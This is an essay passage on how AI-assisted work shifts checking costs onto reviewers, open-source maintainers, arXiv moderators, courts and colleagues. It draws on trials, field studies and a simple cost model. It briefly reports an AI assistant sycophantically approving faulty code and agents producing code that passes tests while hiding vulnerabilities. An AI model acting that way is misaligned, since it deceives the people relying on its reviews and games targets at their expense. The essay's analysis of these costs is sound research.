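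| | Estimated change in time | Confidence interval | A 100-minute task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 119 minutes |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 82 minutes |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 96 minutes |

Taken at face value, the follow-up suggests that AI had begun to save time, but both of its intervals include zero. The returning developers' result differs markedly from the first trial's, and the two intervals overlap only between +2% and +9%. The new developers' result is harder to interpret. Some of them worked on smaller, newer projects, where AI should help more, yet the group's estimated saving was smaller than the returning developers'. That difference may well be chance, since the intervals are so wide.

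The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had left some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

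An invented example shows how this distorts the estimate. A developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI saves 5 minutes on each of seven tasks and 60 minutes on each of the other three, so it saves 215 minutes out of 1,000, or 21.5%. If the developer keeps those three out of the study to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand, the study covers only the other seven and the measured saving is 5%. The estimate is too low even though random assignment works properly for the seven tasks, because they are the ones where AI saves the least time.

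AI's measured advantage also shrinks if the keenest users of AI don't take part. A third problem is that some developers in the follow-up did not finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the longest and most tedious of these tasks, the ones they complete make working without AI look faster than it is, which again shrinks AI's measured advantage.

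METR (2026) therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on how much AI was helping these developers. In the first trial, developers overestimated the benefit of AI but could tell which tasks it suited better. The tasks they withheld from the follow-up therefore probably did offer larger savings than the rest, even if the savings were smaller than the developers imagined. This supports the direction of METR's correction but doesn't show how large it should be. METR adds that the problem seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, though the missing developers may include the most active users of AI.

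METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the selection worse, since some developers may have refused because of the money as well as a growing attachment to AI. The first trial also had some selection. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. If others did the same, AI may have slowed those developers' work as a whole by less than 19%.

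Agents also made time harder to record. Developers often started an agent and then worked on something unrelated until it finished. Counting the whole period would make AI look slower than it was, while leaving out time spent checking on the agent would make it look faster. Some developers also said that the quality of their finished work, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, differed depending on whether they could use AI. Recorded times overstate the benefit of AI if it saves time by producing worse code that somebody else has to repair. They may understate the benefit if a task takes just as long but ends up with better tests.

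The follow-up's estimates are for total time and don't show how much of it developers spent checking. Developers could have sped up because newer agents made fewer mistakes and checking took less time, or because they had started checking less. Fewer mistakes would reduce the burden, while less checking might pass it on to a reviewer or a user.

### Later experiments with coding agents

METR has tried to get around the refusals by letting everyone use AI. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours to speed up the same program for fine-tuning an AI model. Each was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

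The pilot shows that a better model can save people a lot of time compared with an older one. It does not show how either model compares with working without AI, because no participants worked that way. Much of the checking was also easy, since participants could run the program and see whether it had become faster. The saving might be smaller on work that only a careful reader can judge.

A trial can also miss problems that appear after the timed task ends. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students one of two AI tools for building a simple browser game. One was an agent that edited the student's code directly. The other was a chatbot that could not see the code and gave only short, generic examples, so students had to write or adapt most of the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an old model by 2026.

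The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. However, they scored much lower than the chatbot group on 12 questions about their own code, which they had to answer while seeing only short extracts of it. They could review every edit before accepting it and read the agent's summaries, but this evidently did not teach them as much as writing the code. Those who accepted edits automatically or pasted in the task description as a prompt tended to understand less, although they may have been less interested to begin with.

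Finally, both groups had 20 minutes to add features to their games with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better on average, because they started with better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the agent group did worse. The participants were students rather than professionals, and both groups had some AI help, so the trial is weak evidence of how much time agents save at work. But it suggests that saving time on a first version can leave people with less of the understanding they need to check or change the code later.

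Another randomized trial, by Anthropic, also found a downside to AI help. In it, 52 software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar Python library. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that those with AI help averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had just used, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. The AI group finished only marginally sooner. That small time saving doesn't make up for the lower scores when a task is meant to teach, but engineers may lose less by using AI on routine tasks they already understand.

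Evidence from companies is more favorable to agents but less conclusive about cause. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a field study at Microsoft by Murphy-Hill and colleagues, in which developers who adopted the coding agents Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI had more pull requests accepted afterward, and the increase lasted. The developers were not assigned to agents at random, so those who adopted them may have differed from the rest in other ways. Accepted pull requests are a better measure than lines of code because somebody has usually checked them, but they do not measure how long the checking took. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) reports that code reviews took longer after firms adopted agents, based on data from 718 firms.

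## How checking passes to colleagues, maintainers and editors

Most timed trials measure the person who uses the AI assistant. When that person sends the work on, a colleague often has to judge it, and judging work has not become easier at the same rate as producing it. The sender's time record shows a saving even if the colleague loses more time than the sender gained. Economists call a burden that falls on someone outside the decision an externality.

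A reviewer can take on the extra checking by spending longer, or avoid it by looking less closely, handing the job to software or refusing some of the work. Reviewers who spend longer at least notice the extra hours, while a lighter review seems to save everyone time until an error turns up.

### A company that set out to double its output

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured in merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the company had roughly met that goal. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

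Developers do not seem to have gamed the target. Splitting work into smaller pieces would have shrunk the pull requests, but the median one grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. It is less clear how much of the doubling AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it and how heavily. He and colleagues' main estimate is that a developer's own use of AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, and AI may or may not have caused it.

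Reviewers could not keep up with the growth in pull requests. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share covered by AI review tools rose from 19% to 84%.

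Because the total grew so much, these percentages are easier to read as counts. For every 100 pull requests before the target, they work out roughly as follows:

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without comment | 50 | 150 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People therefore commented on more pull requests in total than before, but there were also more reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approved without comment about twice as many as before. These counts suggest that much of the additional checking was done by software or not done at all. They don't prove that reviewers became careless, because a reviewer can read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment.

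Lighter review does not seem to have let through a lot of broken code. That should have led developers to undo more changes, but the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly across the company and did not rise among developers who took up AI. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or much of the old human review had never caught many problems.

Reverts are a crude measure, though. He and colleagues point out that reverts miss untraced defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. Bug-fixing pull requests per developer also grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, and the data can't show whether the bugs were old or came from the new code. The study is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality but provides little evidence on whether quality declined slowly.

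Pull requests that the company labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9% more human comments. This fits Chen and Stratton's finding that reviews took longer after firms adopted agents. But the 20% measures elapsed time, including waiting, so the increase in reviewers' effort could be larger or smaller.

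The company's target was based on the number of merged pull requests, so it included the whole gain but did not measure the change in review. The company was also an unusually favorable place for AI because it had many new projects and no limit on spending on AI tools.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) is a broader study, covering 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, and its results are less dramatic. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI throughout the study period. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell for both kinds. Some of the code without traces was probably AI-written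 too, so the comparison can't cleanly separate the effect of AI from a general decline in how closely people review code.

### Whether review explains the gap between code and releases

If reviewers are the bottleneck, AI should increase the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and compared how their activity changed. They looked at autocomplete tools like the early GitHub Copilot, at agents that work alongside the developer, and at agents that work alone:

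| Activity compared with before AI | Autocomplete only | All three kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 3.3 times | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests opened | 1.1 times | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for use) | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |

The 180% rise in commits is widely contrasted with the 30% rise in releases, but only the first figure includes agents that work alone. Without those agents, commits still rose by about 140%, much more than releases.

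Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that remains at each later stage, including review. In their model, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily more output from one stage can make up for a shortage of human effort at the next. A value of 0 would mean that it cannot do so at all, and 0.25 fits their data best. At that value, producing much more code is of limited use unless people also do more of the work that follows. They call the estimate suggestive because the model is highly simplified. The model also treats human effort as the same at every stage, so it cannot separate review from other work, and the published comparison does not measure the time people spent reviewing.

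With autocomplete, commits rose 36%, pull requests 11% and releases 10%. Nearly all of the drop in these gains came between commits and pull requests, before a colleague would normally review the work. Reviewers could have caused it only indirectly, for instance if developers held work back because they expected a long wait for review.

Agents that work alongside a developer are a different case. Pull requests rose by about 65% but releases by only 20%. Review may well explain part of that gap, but the study doesn't show how much. Testing and deciding what users need could also contribute. A single release can include any number of changes, so a team that publishes every month may write twice as much code without releasing more often. The company that He and colleagues followed kept accepting most of its new code by reviewing differently, so a shortage of reviewers need not hold back output.

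The job of sorting can also fall to the public. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The share with fewer than ten ratings in their first three months rose from 79% to 86% during 2025. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps were poor or users never found them.

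### Strangers' code and volunteer maintainers

A company can decide how its employees divide their time, but in an open-source project, a small group of experienced people, often volunteers, has to judge whatever strangers propose. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) examined whether AI adds to this group's work.

When GitHub Copilot launched in June 2021, it officially supported only five programming languages. One study compared Microsoft-owned projects in those languages with projects in other languages, before and after the launch. It found that the least active contributors made 43.5% more commits and opened 17.7% more pull requests. The most active quarter of contributors reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits of their own. Pull requests also needed 2.4% more follow-up changes to meet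 the projects' standards.

This pattern is consistent with AI helping newcomers write code and leaving veterans to check it. But a 6.5% rise in reviews seems too small to explain a 19% fall in commits unless each review also took much longer, and the study counted reviews, not the hours spent on them. Xu and colleagues also could not see who used Copilot, and access was restricted for most of the period, which ended in July 2022, so anything else that affected the two groups of languages differently could have contributed. Copilot was also primitive by 2026 standards. Agents that write whole pull requests could add far more to reviewers' work, or less if their code is better.

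Some maintainers have stopped paying for bug reports. Xu and colleagues cite cURL, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, whose maintainers ended its bug bounty, a program that paid people for reporting security flaws, in January 2026. They had received a flood of AI-generated reports that took up their attention and led to nothing useful. With AI, a plausible report takes almost no effort to write, and one payment can make up for many rejected reports, but the maintainers have to investigate each one. Ending the bounty removed a reason to send bad reports, but it also took the reward away from people who found real flaws.

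Elsewhere on GitHub, a lot of AI-assisted code gets no outside check. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that among pull requests written by a person with AI, 79.0% of those accepted and 59.9% of those closed without acceptance had no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. Projects accepted such work faster and with less scrutiny when it came from people with little stake in the code than when it came from core members. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human-written pull requests within the same projects. Most of the AI-generated ones got no review, and AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place. Human comments were often further instructions to an agent, so simply counting them would overstate human oversight.

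These projects had no reviewer to take on the work the sender saved, so any error is left for whoever next has to change or run the code.

### Polished but empty work in offices

The evidence on office work comes from asking people, because there is no equivalent of a pull request history. The best-known survey is about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance. The examples in BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* include slick slides, lengthy reports and code without context. BetterUp, a coaching company, ran the survey online with the Stanford Social Media Lab in September 2025, questioning 1,150 full-time US desk workers.

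Forty percent of respondents said they had received workslop in the previous month, and they estimated that each instance took 1 hour and 51 minutes to deal with. In BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 53% of employees admit to sending it at least some of the time. Fortune (2025) reports that just under half of workslop passed between colleagues at the same level, while 18% of respondents had received it from people who report to them and 16% from people above them.

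According to BetterUp, the figure of nearly two hours is about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work themselves. AB Magazine, an accountancy magazine, quotes the same comparison. The most natural reading is that AI added about 20 minutes, and the recipient would have spent the other hour and a half on the same piece of work anyway.

This matters a great deal for the survey's headline cost, which is over $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 employees. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee and assumes that 40% of employees are affected:

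10,000 × 0.40 × $186 × 12 ≈ $8.9 million

If only 20 of every 111 minutes are additional, the added cost is about $1.6 million, much less than the headline figure.

The survey has other weaknesses. People estimated their time from memory, and the developers in METR's first trial misjudged whether AI had made them faster or slower. A recipient often can't know whether a colleague used AI, and may blame AI for a bad report written without it. The definition also includes only AI work that disappoints. Good AI-assisted work may save recipients time by being clearer, so the survey can't show whether offices lose time overall. BetterUp sells services to employers who worry about such problems. The survey is decent evidence that many office workers feel they are cleaning up after other people's AI use, but it doesn't reliably measure how many hours this takes them.

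### A cap on papers

Before AI, the time and effort it took to write a paper limited how much researchers could ask others to read. arXiv, a free online repository where scientists post papers, usually before peer review, relied on this limit. Its volunteer moderators had to restrain only the occasional person who submitted far more than the rest.

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced that arXiv would limit every submitter, in every subject, to two new papers a month from October 1, 2026. Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or about 22 for every 100 papers. Boboris says that AI tools are helping to drive the growth,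 and describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

The cap returns part of the burden to authors, who must now decide which of their papers most deserve a moderator's time, but it doesn't make any paper easier to judge. It also treats a careful author with three good papers the same as a careless one with three bad ones. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, notes that rejected papers count toward the limit and objects that the supply of volunteers now determines how much science enters the record each month. That description is fair, but without the cap the same volunteers would have to read faster or let papers wait, and either would also harm authors.

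An earlier restriction passed the checking to journals and conferences. Singh (2025) reports that in October 2025 arXiv's computer science section stopped taking survey articles and position papers without proof that a journal or conference had accepted them after peer review. Journals and conferences are short of reviewers themselves. Fortune (2026) describes fake AI-generated papers as threatening to overwhelm peer review, and cites a study finding that more than half of researchers probably use AI tools when they review other people's work. Like the software company, journals and conferences seem to be handling a large volume of AI-assisted work partly with AI-assisted checking.

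### Made-up citations in court

A judge can't cap the number of arguments in a case in the same way, and a lawyer can't safely ignore what the other side has filed. If a filing cites a decision that doesn't exist, someone has to search for it and then make sure the search didn't miss it.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-generated falsehoods. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). With few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such falsehoods, so the count misses fabrications that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. He started the database to find out whether the problem was real, and now thinks that there are not that many cases, all things considered.

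The number of cases also seems to be falling. The database has 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. Some of the decline may disappear as more decisions come to light. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that the database listed about 712 decisions in late December 2025. The current total minus the 2026 cases is 944, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 of the earlier cases later. A similar delay could erase much of the difference between the first and third quarters, though probably not the whole drop in the fourth.

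*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. Many of them turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer, and they are badly placed to check its output. The opposing side's lawyers have the skill and the databases to check it, so the work falls to them and the court, and their client may pay for the extra work.

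Nobody has measured how many hours this checking takes across the courts. Judges occasionally order compensation for it, though most recipients of bad AI work never receive any. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that in a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a judge ordered an attorney who had relied on fictitious citations and holdings in three filings to pay the other side's legal costs, up to $10,000.

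The errors that remain may also take longer to find. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court, which observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations. A search exposes an invented case in a minute or two, but to catch a false quotation from a real case, somebody has to open the decision and read it. Fewer fabricated citations could therefore mean that courts spend less time checking, or about the same time on harder errors.

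Some fabrications get past both lawyers and judges. In a Georgia criminal case, Charlotin's database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI that produced false citations, and in May 2026 the state's supreme court threw out the trial court's order and sent the case back. Even when a judge spots a fake citation, the decision explaining the problem may repeat it, and a later researcher could take it for real. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how legal databases have begun to label decisions that contain citations nobody can verify. The publishers' editors therefore now do some of the checking too.

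## What checking costs and when it is worth doing

A legal publisher's editor who labels a fake citation is doing work that the lawyer who filed it could have done in a minute or two. But if an AI assistant is rarely wrong and its mistakes do little harm, checking everything it produces can take more time than the mistakes would waste.

### A simple cost model

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose someone uses an AI assistant for a task that takes 60 minutes by hand. If they check the output, the average cost in minutes is:

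*g* + *v* + *pqr* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L*

- *g* is the time spent prompting and waiting (5 minutes).
- *v* is the time spent checking (15 minutes).
- *p* is the chance that the output contains an error (0.3).
- *q* is the chance that the check catches an error if there is one (0.8).
- *r* is the time it takes to repair an error that the check catches (40 minutes).
- *L* is the loss from a missed error, whoever suffers it, converted into minutes of work (200 minutes).

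With these numbers, the total for checked use is 5 + 15 + 9.6 + 12 = 41.6 minutes. Without the check, no time goes to checking or repair, but every error gets through, so the total is *g* + *pL*, or 65 minutes. Using the assistant is therefore better than doing the task by hand only if somebody checks its work.

Comparing the two formulas shows that checking pays when:

*v* < *pq*(*L* − *r*)

The right-hand side is the average time a check saves. A check finds an error with probability *pq*, and finding one means spending 40 minutes on a repair instead of losing 200 minutes. Here the average saving is 38.4 minutes, and the check takes 15.

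If a better assistant makes errors only 5% of the time, the same check saves just 6.4 minutes on average and is no longer worth doing. The average time lost is 23.6 minutes with checking and 15 without. With the other numbers unchanged, checking breaks even at an error rate of about 12%.

The loss from a missed error matters just as much. If a missed error wasted 10,000 minutes, about a month of full-time work, checking would be worthwhile even if only one output in 500 contained an error. Users can roughly estimate the error rate from experience. The average loss is harder to judge, because it may depend mostly on a few disasters that a particular user has never seen.

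People can also choose how long to check. Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it raises *q* by more than 1/(*p*(*L* − *r*)), which is about 2 percentage points when 30% of outputs contain errors and 12.5 points when 5% do. In principle, this gives users a stopping point they would otherwise lack, but they have to guess most of the numbers.

The model assumes that work done by hand has no errors, which makes that work look better than it is. It also leaves out false alarms and assumes that repairs always succeed.

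### When the loss falls on someone else

The user pays for prompting, checking and repair, but a missed error may cost them nothing. The comparison then looks quite different to the user than it does for everyone together:

| Average cost in minutes | With checking | Without checking |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 30% of outputs, everyone's costs | 41.6 | 65 |
| Errors in 30% of outputs, user's costs only | 29.6 | 5 |
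| Errors in 5% of outputs, everyone's costs | 23.6 | 15 |
| Errors in 5% of outputs, user's costs only | 21.6 | 5 |

At the higher error rate, a user who thinks only of their own time skips the check. They save 55 minutes compared with doing the task by hand, while other people lose 60 minutes on average.

Such a user would have no reason to check even if checking took no time, because finding an error would leave them with 40 minutes of repairs. With these numbers, checking would become worthwhile for them personally only once they bore just over half of the loss from a missed error. Professional pride, a reputation to protect or a strict manager can also give people a reason to check, which may be why many check work they could get away with sending unchecked.

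At the lower error rate, skipping the check takes the least total time, but the people who receive the work still lose 10 minutes on average. They may reasonably object to that.

The number of recipients matters too. If the sender skips a 15-minute check and ten recipients each do it themselves, the checking takes 150 minutes in total.

### How sycophancy makes checks less effective

Sycophancy lowers *q*, because the assistant may approve faulty work and the user may look less closely at a welcome answer. If *q* fell from 0.8 to 0.4 in the original example, checked use would total 60.8 minutes, slightly more than doing the task by hand. Checking would still be better than not checking, but a 15-minute check that caught less than about 31% of errors would not be worth doing.

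Sycophancy can also mean that a user has to do a check that a stricter assistant would have made unnecessary. In the earlier example of two assistants reviewing code, 21% of the programs the agreeable one approved were wrong, compared with 4% for the stricter one.

A 15-minute check is worth doing when the chance of an error is above about 12%. A user of the stricter assistant can therefore accept its approval without checking, while a user of the agreeable one still has to do the full check. Users who skip the check lose an average of about 43 minutes per approved program to missed errors with the agreeable assistant, compared with 9 with the stricter one. These figures assume that people are as good at catching the errors an assistant overlooked as any others, which may be optimistic, because those errors could be subtler.

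### Review and redo in GDPval

OpenAI has published a similar calculation based on professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Other experts compared the AI models' work with a professional's without being told which was which.

Professionals reported needing an average of 404 minutes per task for a set of 220 tasks. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a model's work. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes to produce its version, 90 times as fast as the professional.

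Patwardhan and colleagues then asked what would happen if a professional tried the model once, reviewed the result and did the whole task by hand if it was not good enough. They counted a result as good enough if experts rated it better than the human version, which happened 39% of the time for GPT-5. The average time is then:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The professional saves about 44 minutes per task, so the 90-fold speed-up shrinks to 1.12. Of the gross saving of roughly 400 minutes, redoing rejected work takes 246 and review takes 109. The same calculation for three older models shows how much the result depends on the quality of the output:

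| Model | Good enough | Speed-up before review | After one try, with review and redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

GPT-4o was the fastest of the four, but using it would have slowed the professional down. If the professional could keep asking GPT-5 for new versions before giving up, the speed-up would rise to 1.39.

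This is the cost model above with *q* set to 1, meaning that the reviewer catches every unsatisfactory result and missed errors add no cost. Real reviewers are less reliable. The experts agreed about which version was better only 71% of the time, although a disagreement over quality does not always mean that one of them missed an error.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out losses from catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures, or about 2% of all its results, as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommending fraud. If reviewers missed a fifth of these (a made-up figure), an average loss of about 200 hours per missed failure would cancel the whole saving.

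Other assumptions make the saving look too small. The most common rating for GPT-5's failures was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic. If professionals redid only those, the average time would fall to about 185 minutes and the speed-up would be 2.2. The calculation is also based on professionals starting over, when they could often repair the model's version, and it leaves out the time normally spent reviewing human work.

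All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models' work should need less redoing. But if every result still got a 109-minute review, the speed-up could never exceed about 3.6 times, even with a model that was always right. For a larger speed-up, people would have to review faster or skip some reviews.

### Cheap production and expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around this limit. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) In their theory, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls more slowly, if at all, because it depends on people:

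cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / experience

The feedback delay is how long it takes to learn the outcome. For a programming error that stops code from running, it is milliseconds, while for an investment in a start-up it can be years. A long delay is a burden even if the check itself is short, because whoever approves the work remains responsible until the outcome is known. Experience reduces this burden by helping an expert foresee the outcome, but if wages rise faster than experience, the most experienced checkers also cost the most per check.

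A firm finds it worthwhile to automate a task if an agent can do it for less than a person's wage. It can afford to verify the task if doing so costs less than its verification budget. The two conditions divide all tasks into four regimes, shown here with invented numbers for an economy of 100 tasks:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone (40 tasks) | Runaway risk zone (20 tasks) |
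| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone (10 tasks) | Pure tacit zone (30 tasks) |

The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to verify. In this example, it is 60% − 50% = 10%. This understates the problem, because agents can cheaply do 20 tasks that nobody can afford to verify. Catalini and colleagues note that the gap can be negative even when some such tasks remain.

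They expect many firms to use agents for such tasks anyway. A firm that expects to bear little of the loss from a failure has the same reason to skip verification as the user who spends 5 minutes instead of 29.6. The resulting work can meet every target and still not do what people wanted. Examples in the paper include code that passes its tests but contains a hidden vulnerability, and an educational AI that keeps students happy by giving them the answers.

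The theory measures this hidden loss by multiplying the amount of work agents do by the share nobody verifies and by how far the agents have drifted from what people intended. If agents did 1,000 hours of work, a third of it went unverified and the drift was 10%, the loss would be about 33 hours.

Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen for two reasons. More computing power makes more tasks cheap to automate, and people gain less experience because fewer junior employees do the routine work that teaches them to judge results. In the simplest version of the theory, halving the amount of routine work eventually halves people's experience and doubles the cost of verification, unless they get extra practice elsewhere. Experts also help automate their own jobs, because their corrections become training data.

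The paper proposes several remedies, including simulated practice, tools that make agents' work easier to inspect, and liability rules that make firms pay for more of the harm.

### Weaknesses in the theory

Catalini and colleagues do not fit their theory to data, and their main conclusions depend heavily on its assumptions. They prove that agents can cheaply do nearly every task if computing power grows without limit, and that people's experience limits how many tasks they can afford to verify. These proofs do not show how low the limit on verification is or whether it will fall.

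The assumption that only verified agent work adds to useful output is questionable. In the cost model, an assistant with a 5% error rate still produces fine work in 95% of unchecked outputs. Unverified work may be riskier, but treating it as worthless exaggerates how much verification limits growth.

The theory also makes verification hard to automate by definition. Once a computer can do a check, for instance by running a test, that check counts as ordinary production. Verification then covers only the checks that still need a person, so it is no surprise that human time limits it. The important question for predicting how much time people will spend checking is how quickly checks move from verification to production.

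*In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), MIT Sloan's press release about the paper, goes further and describes the time a person needs to check AI work as "fixed by biology". But under the paper's formula, the cost can fall because better tools can shorten the feedback delay. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 447*, Clark (2026) enjoyed the paper's ideas but suspected that the economic theory was there more for show than to support the argument.

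The software company that doubled its output is a partial test of the theory. The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, as the theory predicts, but developers did not undo their changes more often. Supporters of the theory can say that the damage will appear later, which makes the theory hard to refute. A fairer test would set a deadline in advance, for example by comparing the faults found in reviewed and unreviewed code after two years.

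### Proofs that a computer can check

In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by another internal model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing power as ChatGPT Pro uses in about three hours of thinking. A specialist could easily take longer than that to check one by hand.

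But some of the manuscripts did not need that kind of checking. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, reports that about 45% of them came with some code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. If Lean accepts a complete proof, nobody has to search the argument for gaps.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, which catches small slips like this that a human reader can overlook. The error did more damage because other work had already built on it. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that another 14 proofs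 had needed repairs by October 10, which they consider normal for frontier mathematics. These counts do not give an error rate, since reading the rest carefully would take much longer than four days.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but a person still has to check that this statement is the one they care about. Xena's post gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The code states this for natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempt to prove it. A slip that made a theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of the wrong statement.

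Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise. One manuscript reports a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw the Lean code and assumed it covered the conjecture would be mistaken.

A Lean expert can usually compare the two statements easily, but sometimes it takes much more work. In the company Axiom's computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully, and considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right. Running the check can also take a lot of computing power. The same author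 ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and needed a machine with 96 processor cores to finish.

Even so, this greatly reduces human checking. In the cost model's terms, Lean brings *q* close to 1 for errors of reasoning and takes almost none of the reader's time. The remaining *v* is the time spent reading the statement, so Lean saves the most time when a short statement has a long proof. The supplier can also do much of the preparation. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company helped put the proofs of an earlier set of results into Lean and takes responsibility for their correctness.

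This is consistent with Catalini and colleagues, who list mathematical proofs among the things that are easy to verify. The manuscripts are evidence against the idea that checking time is fixed, but we can learn little from them about office work. A theorem states exactly what its proof must establish, but nobody can write down everything that would make a market summary or legal advice good. Software can still check parts of this work, such as the arithmetic in a report or whether the cited cases exist.

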